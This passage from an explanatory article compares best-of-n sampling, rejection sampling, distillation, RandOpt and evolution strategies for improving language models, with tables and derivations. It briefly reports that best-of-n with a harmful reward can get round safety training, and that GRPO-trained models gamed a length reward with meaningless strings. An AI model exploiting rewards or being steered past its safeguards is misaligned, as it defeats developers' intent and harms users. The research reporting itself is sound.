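| n | Zuma | Ramaphosa | Ramaphosa, with advice | Average reward | KL divergence | Upper bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 3.17 |

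Most of the gain comes from the first few answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the reward model scores a best-of-n answer above a single ordinary answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This is because the ordinary answer is like one more draw, as likely as any of the others to be the best. The limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

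Best-of-n can also find rare answers, which helps attackers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who draws 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-n with a reward for harmful answers can be an effective way around a model's safety training.

### How far does it move from the original model?

The last column of the table comes from a simple formula:

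KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, suppose the model never writes the same answer twice. Let F be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n picks that answer only if it is one of the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower, so its probability is multiplied by n · F^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the picked answers, which is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln F. For the best of n draws, ln F averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

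Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The true KL divergence is lower when answers repeat, because extra draws then change the policy less. In the example, the divergence can't go above 1.61, the value for a policy that always gives the answer with advice. For one prompt the researchers tried on a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 draws. The formula is much more accurate for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word. Earlier comparisons that relied on it, including Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation, therefore sometimes made best-of-n look worse than it was, but never better.

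Doubling n doubles the computation but adds less than 0.69 to the bound on how far best-of-n can move from the original model. The bound is 5.9 units for n = 1,000 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. OpenAI let the model it trained to write cheerful text move 10 units from the original, and best-of-n would need to generate at least 60,000 answers per question to move that far.

### Why the trade-offs are similar

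Training with a KL penalty and best-of-n both start from the reference model's probabilities and shift them towards answers with higher reward. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Best-of-n multiplies it by n · F^(n−1), which also rises with the reward.

In the example, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.56 and an average reward of 1.53. The highest average reward any policy could get at that divergence is 1.55, with β at about 0.72. Best-of-16 gives almost exactly the same probabilities as the best policy with β at 0.25.

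Best-of-n is exactly the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective when the reward is ln F and β is 1/(n − 1), because F^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) · ln F). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result, with a correction for answers that repeat. Choosing n = 4 is therefore like choosing β = 1/3, and drawing more answers is like weakening the penalty.

With ln F as the reward, only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every reward has no effect on best-of-n, although in RLHF it would be like halving β. Avoiding a very bad answer also counts for more than finding an excellent one. Going from better than 10% of answers to better than 20% raises ln F by 0.69, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by only 0.12. In the example, best-of-4 gives "Zuma" 6% of the time, compared with 10% for the best policy at the same distance, but it also gives the answer with advice less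 often (59% against 65%).

In practice, best-of-n can outperform RLHF. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the best policy and DPO also fell short, but best-of-n stayed close to the theoretical limit at every distance. They tested a model with 1 billion weights on summarising Reddit posts, and one with 7 billion on responding to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They tried many settings for each training method and reported the best run. They suggest that the training methods may have fallen short because they used too few answers per prompt or poorly calibrated rewards, but they leave the cause open.

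These results don't mean developers should stop training. Reaching the far end of the limit took almost 10,000 answers per question, which the researchers call impractical for a deployed chatbot. The experiment also measured success by the reward model's scores, so we can't tell from it which method people would prefer. A small KL divergence is useful mainly because it suggests the model has kept its other abilities.

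### Making the best answers into training examples

Developers can avoid generating n answers each time the model is used by training it on the best ones. In rejection sampling, they draw several answers to each of many prompts, keep the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tune the model on those with the same loss as supervised fine-tuning. (The name comes from a statistical method that draws from a simple distribution and rejects draws that fail a test.) Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods of training on preferences.

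How developers choose the winners affects what the model learns. Lambert's example has five prompts with four scored answers each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, where the best score is only 0.6. The model could then miss training on the prompts it answers worst. A pass-or-fail test has a similar effect, because a prompt that the model never gets right contributes no examples.

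*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats rejection sampling as a reinforcement learning algorithm, under the name RAFT. In policy gradient terms, every answer the developers keep has an advantage of 1 and every discarded answer has an advantage of 0. So the discarded answers don't change the weights, whereas in GRPO a low-scoring answer makes the model less likely to write similar text.

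Meta relied heavily on this method for its Llama 2 chatbots. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the first four RLHF versions used only rejection sampling, and Meta then added PPO on top. The 70-billion-weight model wrote the answers and a reward model selected the best ones. Meta used these to train the smaller models too. Version 3 learned only from version 2's answers and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta reports that it solved this problem in later versions by including the best answers from all the earlier ones.

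The Llama 2 paper compares the two methods by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers per prompt, but draws them all before the model changes. Meta's version of PPO draws one answer per prompt, but each batch comes from the newly updated model. Repeating rejection sampling over several versions of the model reduces the difference in depth.

Rejection sampling is still used, particularly to train agents. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call it a standard method for this in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. In *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, attempted computer tasks through three different agent programs. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a different model with 9 billion weights, on the 40,820 runs that passed every test. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, with rejection sampling between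 two stages of its reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four answers per question, and the researchers train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the answers that pass checks for correctness and consistency.

Discarding a whole failed run can waste good work, because an agent may take many correct steps before a mistake. Slinko and colleagues had another AI model judge each step of the failed runs. They kept those runs in the training data but did not train the model to imitate the wrong steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, ordinary rejection sampling improved the success rate by 2.4% and their method improved it by 3.7%.

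### Teaching a model to imitate its own best-of-n

Best-of-n distillation goes further and trains the model to give each answer in a single draw as often as the original model would give it using best-of-n. If this worked perfectly for n = 4, the model in the example would output "Zuma" 6% of the time.

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine two kinds of training to do this. The first is supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n answers, which trains the model to cover all the good answers but can leave some probability on bad ones. The second is a policy gradient that rewards an answer for its rank among the reference model's answers. This makes bad answers less likely but can narrow the model's output to a few good ones. On a summarisation task, an equal mix of the two matched the best-of-n probabilities well, as measured by KL divergence in both directions.

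The method can also be repeated. Taking the best of four answers from a model that already behaves like best-of-4 is equivalent to taking the best of 16 from the original. Developers can therefore use n = 2 in each round. Ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, without ever drawing 1,024 answers to one question. If the reward model is flawed, the over-optimisation compounds too.

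The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google used an improved version of this method in the reinforcement learning stage of training its Gemma 3 models. The rewards included scores from models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and rewards for correct answers to maths problems.

Developers who plan to use best-of-n can train the model for it. A model that will have 16 attempts needs only one good answer, so it can try varied approaches. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on maths problems with a Gemma model of 2 billion weights. Training the model to imitate the best of 16 of its own answers improved its best-of-n accuracy, but reinforcement learning that rewarded the selected answer improved it more.

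### How much of the culling story fits?

Plain best-of-n matches Grey's warehouse better than RLHF does. It generates candidate answers partly by chance, tests them, keeps the top scorer and discards the rest. Two of the four claims, that no model learns and that all of the improvement comes from discarding, hold without changes. Random differences also matter, but they are between texts rather than between models, because the same weights produce every candidate.

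Best-of-n draws its candidate answers from one model, not from many models side by side. The winning answer goes to the user and has no effect on the next set of candidates.

Rejection sampling and distillation add a form of inheritance, since the winning answers shape the next version of the model. They pass on text, which gradient descent uses to calculate how to change the weights. The model that learns from the text can be different from the one that wrote it, as with Qwen and Kimi. Grey's builder instead copies the winner's wiring and alters it at random.

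## How far does picking the best of many random models get?

A developer who took Grey's video literally would make many models with random weights, test them all and keep the best one. How well this works depends on how much the models vary and how rare the good ones are.

### The best of a million draws

If the models' test scores followed a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 models would typically score about 63 (2.5 standard deviations above average), the best of 1,000 about 66 (3.2) and the best of 1,000,000 about 74 (4.9). Going from a thousand models to a million would take a thousand times as much work and add about 8 points. A score of 100 would take about 10^23 models.

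The number of random models needed grows even faster if a good model must have many separate traits. Suppose there are twenty, such as replying in the user's language and not inventing sources, and each random model has an independent 50% chance of having each one. Then about one model in a million (2^20) has all twenty. For a hundred traits, it is about one in 10^30.

This is only an illustration, because real traits aren't independent. A model that can write a grammatical sentence probably has many related abilities, which makes selection easier than the example suggests. But 50% is very generous for a network with random weights, which normally produces gibberish. Working in rounds, as Grey's builder does, needs far fewer models, because each round starts from the best models from the last one.

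*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random weights would give almost exactly the same predictions as the trained Pythia 31M, a very small language model with about 31 million weights. The estimate is one in 10^360,000,000, which is like correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The chance of drawing a useful model is higher, because other networks could be just as good while making different predictions.

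### What a gradient adds

Gradient descent doesn't rely on randomly drawing a good model, and it takes little compute to calculate the direction of each change. By a standard estimate used in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and working backwards to get the gradient, which contains one slope per weight, takes another 4. Getting all 7 billion slopes for a model with 7 billion weights therefore takes three times as much compute as just running it. Finding those slopes by changing one weight at a time would take 7 billion extra runs.

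A test score, by contrast, is a single number. Learning which of 5,000 models scored highest gives only about as much information as the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish between 2^12, or roughly 4,000, models.

In a model with d weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the loss by 1/√d as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half the time it makes the loss worse. With 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 1/84,000. The best of 1,000 random steps reduces the loss by about 1/26,000 as much as the gradient step does, and the best of a million by about 1/17,000 as much. *How to Guess a Gradient* (Singhal, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) notes that methods that measure the slope along one chosen direction at a time had struggled to scale beyond small networks.

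RLHF also starts from a single score for each answer, but it uses the policy gradient to calculate how to change every weight. Picking the best of many random models uses the score only to decide which models to keep.

### Guessing until the network fits

Random guessing works when the network has very little to learn. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang et al. (2023) drew random weights until a network classified every training image correctly, a method they call guess-and-check. They used LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with more than 10,000 weights. It had to tell two kinds of image apart, using between 2 and 32 training examples.

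The guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent, even though a network of that size can get every training image right and still misclassify 10,000 new ones. Chiang et al. explain this with the volume hypothesis. They argue that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, the ones that also work on new data take up much more space than the ones that don't, so even a random search usually finds one that works.

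Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had reached a similar view. They estimated how often gradient descent arrives at each solution, and how often random networks that fit the same data would give that solution. The two sets of probabilities matched closely, which suggests that gradient descent isn't the main reason neural networks find simple solutions. Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, attribute the preference for simple solutions to the design of the networks. Random weights tend to produce simple functions in ordinary designs, and guess-and-check stopped generalising in a design without that tendency.

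Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the 2023 comparison by Chiang et al., which had started gradient descent from unusually large weights. These weights made the network very confident, so once it classified the training images correctly, the loss was close to zero and training almost stopped. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from those weights averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guessing averaged 82.8%. From weights of the usual size, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guessing did no better than before. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on guessed networks that already fitted the training images, and almost all of them improved.

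In slides for a talk on the 2023 work, Chiang, Ni and colleagues had warned that gradient descent would do much better without their method of comparing only networks with similar losses.

The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks with weights of only +1 or −1, using 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten categories. Random guesses would label all 600 images correctly once in 10^600 attempts, so finding such networks by random sampling was infeasible. The researchers instead used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) offers a compatible explanation, which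 is that good solutions can occupy a small volume when data is scarce, and more data makes that volume relatively larger.

### Similar solutions at very different costs

With enough data, then, selection among random networks might find much the same kind of solution as gradient descent. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for a procedure that chooses at random among all the settings of a large network that fit the training data. If a much smaller network could also fit the data, the chosen network will usually work on new data, with a bound on its error rate that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training examples. It usually works because the settings that make the large network behave like the small one greatly outnumber those that fit the training data but fail elsewhere.

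Madhow and Wang add that such a procedure "cannot be feasibly implemented", because it would take too many attempts. Tossing a coin to label two kinds of image gets 16 images all right about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 images all right about once in 4.3 billion. Real networks don't behave exactly like coins, but Peleg and Hein also describe the number of guesses needed as growing exponentially with the number of examples. With more data, guessing may find better networks but need more attempts to find them.

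### Random changes to a trained model

The strongest evidence for selection comes from starting with a model that has already learned a great deal. In March 2026, Gan and Isola, at MIT, introduced a method called RandOpt, which works as follows:

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of a language model, adding a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Test every copy on the same 200 problems and keep the best 50.
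3. Give each new problem to all 50 copies and return their most common answer.

They tried it on six models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. All had been through pretraining, and five had also been through fine-tuning as assistants. PPO and GRPO used the same amount of computation for training. These are the percentages of correct answers for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights:

| Task | Unaltered model | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
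|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 68.7 |
| OlympiadBench (harder competition maths) | 24.5 | 34.4 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| ROCStories (put five sentences in order) | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
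| USPTO (classify chemical reactions) | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 42.3 |

RandOpt beat both PPO and GRPO in 30 of the 42 combinations of six models and seven tasks. It can also be fast, because the copies can run in parallel. One run with 2,000 copies took 3.2 minutes on 200 high-end chips.

Gan and Isola explain this by saying that good variants are common around a well-trained model, in what they call a thicket. On GSM8K, essentially none of 500 random alterations to a model with 0.5 billion weights matched or beat the original, but 64% did for a model with 32 billion weights. When good alterations are that common, a gradient is hardly needed to find one.

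The thicket depends on pretraining. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to Countdown with models that hadn't been pretrained, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also didn't help a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, and large gains began only at about 1.5 billion. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues mention earlier work in which training just 13 numbers brought a Qwen model to 91% on GSM8K. The change a pretrained model needs for such a task can evidently be very small.

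Part of the improvement came from formatting. In the GSM8K test, a strict checker marks a correct number as wrong if it isn't in the required place. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, RandOpt gained 19.0% of the test questions by fixing the format and 12.3% by solving problems the unaltered model had got wrong, and it lost 0.7% that the unaltered model had got right. Much of GRPO's gain on this test also came from formatting.

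### One winner or fifty votes?

RandOpt resembles Grey's warehouse in that thousands of randomly varied models exist side by side and none of them learns during the search. But the original model learned from text by gradient descent, and the improvement comes partly from discarding the weaker copies and partly from voting.

In the table's comparison, RandOpt had 50 answers per question, while PPO and GRPO had one each. Gan and Isola acknowledge that this puts the other methods at a disadvantage, although it reflects how people normally use them. PPO and GRPO also improved with voting, reaching about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, compared with 85% for RandOpt.

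Keeping only the top copy is a fairer test of picking the best. Cendra and colleagues quote Gan and Isola's results for this with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights, which can be set beside the other methods:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model, one answer | 58.8 | 43.2 |
| Best single copy | 67.9 | 48.5 |
| Unaltered model, majority vote | 69.1 | 50.0 |
| GRPO, one answer | 72.1 | 54.1 |
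| PPO, one answer | 71.6 | 55.9 |
| RandOpt, 50 copies voting | 76.4 | 59.7 |

Selection alone clearly improved on the original model, but less than PPO and GRPO did. Even a vote among the unaltered model's own answers worked slightly better than choosing the best copy.

Gan and Isola also combined the 50 copies into one model, which scored 74.9% on GSM8K. This avoids running 50 models for every question, but it required using gradient descent to fine-tune the original model on the copies' answers.

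A high score can also be partly luck. Suppose 1,000 copies are equally good, and each has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. On a test of 200 questions, the standard deviation of their scores is about 3.2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the top copy will score about 80% by luck alone, but only about 70% on new questions.

Cendra and colleagues saw this effect when they retested 200 candidates from one of their searches. As the scores used for selection rose from about 80% to 88%, accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68%. Testing candidates on 1,000 questions instead of 200 gave better final models.

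Their own method, Bayesian optimisation, uses all the scores so far to choose the next alteration. With 200 candidates, its best single model matched or beat RandOpt's best of 1,000 in most of their tests. So even without a gradient, scores are more useful for guiding the search than for only ranking the results. On MATH-500, however, the models it chose did slightly worse than the unaltered ones.

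### Are the altered weights necessary?

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the large gains, then looked for simpler ways to get them. Changing the weights in one of the model's many layers produced much of the improvement. They then left all the weights unchanged.

In this version, each of the 1,000 candidates is the same model with its own fixed list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. The software adds these numbers to the tokens' logits. One candidate might become slightly more likely to produce "so", and another "therefore". The researchers tested the candidates, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting, as in RandOpt.

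On MATH-500, a 7-billion-weight OLMo model scored 63.3% unaltered, 74.7% with random changes to its weights and 81.3% with random changes to its logits. A majority vote over the model's own answers, without any selection, scored 77.7%. When Dufour and colleagues repeated the comparison using Gan and Isola's original settings and 5,000 candidates, changing weights and changing logits showed no clear difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Of the remaining six, each method did significantly better in three.

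This makes RandOpt look more like best-of-n sampling than like the discovery of thousands of hidden experts. Much of the benefit comes from getting varied answers and combining them, which doesn't require different models. Selection still helped when the model was weak. On Countdown, for example, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached 37.4% with RandOpt but at most 34.3% with voting alone. The largest models tested had 7 billion weights, and Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful variants around larger models.

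### Tasks without a right answer

None of the seven tasks depends on anyone's opinion. Even ROCStories, which Gan and Isola classify as creative writing, has a correct sentence order. Gan and Isola do not report a test of RandOpt on human preferences, and neither do Dufour and colleagues or Cendra and colleagues.

Voting would be hard to use for most chatbot requests. Fifty models may give the same answer to a sum, but fifty helpful replies to a request for advice will probably all be worded differently, so none would be the most common. Gan and Isola say it is unclear how to combine models that write stories, and Dufour and colleagues describe the same limit on open-ended tasks.

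A developer could instead use a reward model, first to choose 50 copies and then to choose among their answers. If 5,000 copies each responded to 200 prompts, the first step would require scoring a million answers, far too many for people to judge. Some copies would probably be chosen because of flaws in the reward model. The second step would be best-of-n sampling with answers from 50 slightly different models.

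Gan and Isola also found that the alterations that helped most on one task often hurt performance on others, and they selected a separate group of copies for each task. A chatbot has to handle all kinds of requests, so its developers would need alterations that help with many tasks at once, which are likely to be much rarer.

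## Do evolution strategies train models by keeping the fittest?

A modern evolution strategy makes randomly altered copies of a model and scores them, as RandOpt does, but it keeps none of them. It uses the scores to work out how to change the original, then makes new copies from the changed original.

### The update, line by line

Call the model's weights θ. Each training step goes like this:

1. The software makes N copies of the model.
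2. It adds random noise to every weight in each copy. Copy i then has the weights θ + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the noise.
3. Each copy answers a set of prompts and receives a reward, R_i.
4. As in GRPO, the software subtracts the average reward from each R_i and divides by the standard deviation. This gives the copy's relative score, Z_i.
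5. It moves the original by the score-weighted average of the noise, then deletes the copies:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i,

where α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which are both 0, and its reward is 10 − (w₁ − 1)² − w₂². The best possible weights are (1, 0), and the original scores 9. With three copies, σ = 2, α = 1 and round numbers for the noise, one step looks like this:

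| | Noise ε | Copy's weights | Reward | Z | Z × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 5 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Copy 2 | (0, −1) | (0, −2) | 5 | 0.71 | (0, −0.71) |
| Copy 3 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | −1.41 | (1.41, 0) |

The last column adds up to (2.12, 0), and dividing by three gives (0.71, 0). The original moves to those weights, and its reward rises from 9 to 9.91.

None of the copies had these weights. The worst copy, copy 3, had the most influence, because its noise lowered w₁ and its negative score reversed that change, pushing w₁ up. In Grey's warehouse, by contrast, a student that fails contributes nothing to the next generation. Replacing the original with the best copy would have lowered the reward from 9 to 5.

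On average, the update points in the direction of the gradient of a smoothed reward, which is the average reward of the models that the noise could produce around θ. An evolution strategy therefore estimates this gradient from trials, without backpropagation. In the policy gradient, the randomness is in the words rather than the weights.

### From one offspring to thirty copies

The first evolution strategy did keep the fittest. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ingo Rechenberg's 1965 method kept the better of one parent and one altered offspring. Later versions, called natural evolution strategies, replaced that choice with a weighted sum of all the candidates. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used such a method to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with results comparable to those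 of reinforcement learning. They used about 10,000 copies per step for networks with at most a few million weights, so training a language model with billions of weights seemed impractical.

In September 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* training a model with evolution strategies using 30 copies. Their software doesn't need to store the copies separately. It generates each copy's noise from a short random seed, adds the noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the result, and subtracts the same noise again. Each copy always picks the most probable next token, so differences in reward come only from the weights.

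Their main test was Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Gan and Isola also used. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the seven models, with the better of two GRPO settings:

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
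| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The researchers gave every method the same total number of scored attempts. They used the same settings for every evolution strategy run but searched for good settings for PPO and GRPO on each model.

### Is it better than reinforcement learning?

Some of the gap on Countdown probably comes from weak runs of the competing methods. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategy code but a different implementation of GRPO. With GRPO, their 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached 56.4% on Countdown, compared with 14.8% in the 2025 paper. With the evolution strategy, it reached 53.0%. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons (two small models on four tasks). Most of the differences were under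 five points, but on Countdown a small Llama model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with the evolution strategy.

Another independent comparison favoured the evolution strategy. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights separately on four tasks. After 300 steps, the evolution strategy was ahead of GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two methods therefore seem roughly comparable on tasks with checkable answers, and which one does better depends on the model and the settings. The 2025 version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* also claimed that evolution strategies learn more from each scored attempt, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version no longer lists that advantage.

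Both versions say that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. The evidence comes from training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to the length of the shortest correct answer. With little or no KL penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy, which had no KL penalty, never did this in four runs at each of two settings.

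Qiu and colleagues suggest that an exploit which works for one exact set of weights often fails when the weights change slightly, so it earns little average reward across the copies. That is plausible, but an exploit such as padding could still work after small changes to the weights. Their experiment used a simple formula as the reward, so it didn't test whether evolution strategies avoid exploiting the flaws of a reward model trained on people's choices.

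### Does the model lose other skills?

Abdi and colleagues found that training the small Qwen model on Countdown with an evolution strategy made it worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. GRPO did not cause this decline. The evolution strategy also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did.

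Most of this movement is a random walk. Each step contains a lot of noise that has nothing to do with the task, and over T steps it adds up to an expected squared distance of

α²Td/N,

where d is the number of weights. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 steps each, 30 copies and α = 0.00075. The formula predicts a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, while GRPO's distances were 1.00 and 1.84. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

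The formula suggests two remedies, and Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, tested both. More copies make each step less noisy, and pulling the weights slightly back towards their starting values after each step limits the drift. These are the changes in accuracy for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained on Countdown, averaged over three runs:

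| Method | Countdown | Average of six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 |
| 30 copies, with the pull | +43.8 to +44.3 | −1.0 to −0.9 |

This team is from the same laboratory as Qiu, at the technology company Cognizant. They also found that lost skills often came back later in training, and that GRPO could cause forgetting too, for example when they trained the model on logic puzzles.

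Training on very few examples may also contribute to forgetting. Abdi and colleagues used only 200, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes their result to overfitting. Ba, Zheng and colleagues found that other skills mostly survived when they trained on larger sets. They could also undo most of the weight changes, keeping only the largest, with little loss of accuracy on the task.

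In some comparisons, an evolution strategy preserves more of the starting model's abilities than reinforcement learning does. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), another Cognizant paper, compared a 7-billion-weight maths model trained with an evolution strategy to a public version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. Across three tests, the model trained with the evolution strategy failed 24 problems that the starting model had solved, and solved 84 that the starting model had failed. For the version trained with reinforcement learning, the figures were 106 and 52.

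All of these tests have right answers. Schweighofer and colleagues say the effect on alignment and safety still needs study. This matters for RLHF because a random walk could weaken a model's earlier training to refuse dangerous requests without changing its maths scores.

### When every copy is worse than the original

Dailey and colleagues found that evolution strategies can keep improving a model even when few or no copies beat the original. If the method worked by finding better copies, training would stop once no copy did. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for 500 steps on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, scoring the original and all 30 copies on the same 800 problems at each step. Early on, many copies did better than the original. Partway through training, the share that did fell to zero or close to it and stayed there for long stretches, but the original kept improving.

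The same thing happened with an OLMo model on Sudoku, and with a network of only 60,000 weights that learned from a random start to recognise handwritten digits. Rechenberg's original rule, which replaced the parent only when an offspring beat it, would have stalled at that point. The example with two weights also shows this pattern, as the copies scored 5, 5 and 1 while the original went from 9 to 9.91.

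Dailey and colleagues explain this with three mechanisms, the first of which is that the noise changes every copy too much. They made 300 copies at each of several noise sizes and at different points in training. Before training, larger noise hardly changed the average reward. After 100 steps, it lowered the reward consistently, and after 500 steps even more so. A trained model is already near a peak in reward, so a large change in almost any direction makes it worse.

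Secondly, the copies' relative scores still contain information about which directions are good. The researchers tested the same 300 directions with small and large noise and found that the scores were correlated, even at noise levels where every copy did worse than the original. This is probably because random steps in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly equal in length. For 7 billion weights, the lengths typically differ by less than a thousandth of one percent. All the copies therefore lose a similar amount of reward from going too far, and subtracting the average reward removes most of that effect.

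The third mechanism is averaging. Part of each copy's noise points along the gradient, and the rest is irrelevant. When the software takes the weighted average, the useful parts add up and the irrelevant parts largely cancel. With 30 copies, the irrelevant movement is about 5.5 (√30) times smaller than with one. In a model with 7 billion weights, the irrelevant movement is still about 15,000 times as large as the useful movement, but such a model can evidently tolerate a lot of random change.

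These effects appear together in the paper's formula for the expected gain from one step:

gain ≈ α|g|² / √(|g|² + σ² tr(Q²)/2 + s²/σ²) − α² tr(Q)/(2N).

Here |g| is the steepness of the reward, and s measures its small, erratic ups and downs. Q describes how sharply the reward curves downwards; tr(Q) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and tr(Q²) is the sum of their squares. If σ is too small, the s²/σ² term dominates, and the erratic ups and downs hide the difference between good and bad directions. If σ is too large, the curvature term dominates.

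In the Sudoku experiment, small noise produced some copies that beat the original, but training progressed much more slowly. The number of copies affects only the last term, the harm from irrelevant movement. Once that term is small, extra copies add little. On Sudoku, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 copies.

### Following only the best of 30

Dailey and colleagues also tested a version closer to selection. At each step, they added the usual large noise to 30 copies of the model and scored them. They then shrank the best copy's noise to the length of a normal update and added it to the original model. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average.

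The other 29 copies can add a lot of information about which way to move the original. Suppose the reward rises steadily in one direction and depends on nothing else. The best of 30 copies is typically about 2.04 standard deviations along that direction. If only that copy's noise is used to update the original, and it is first shrunk to the normal length, the original moves only 37% as far in the useful direction as it would with the weighted average.

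Even this version doesn't keep the best copy. That copy was often worse than the original, and its noise helped only after the researchers scaled it down.

### Could developers use this for human preferences?

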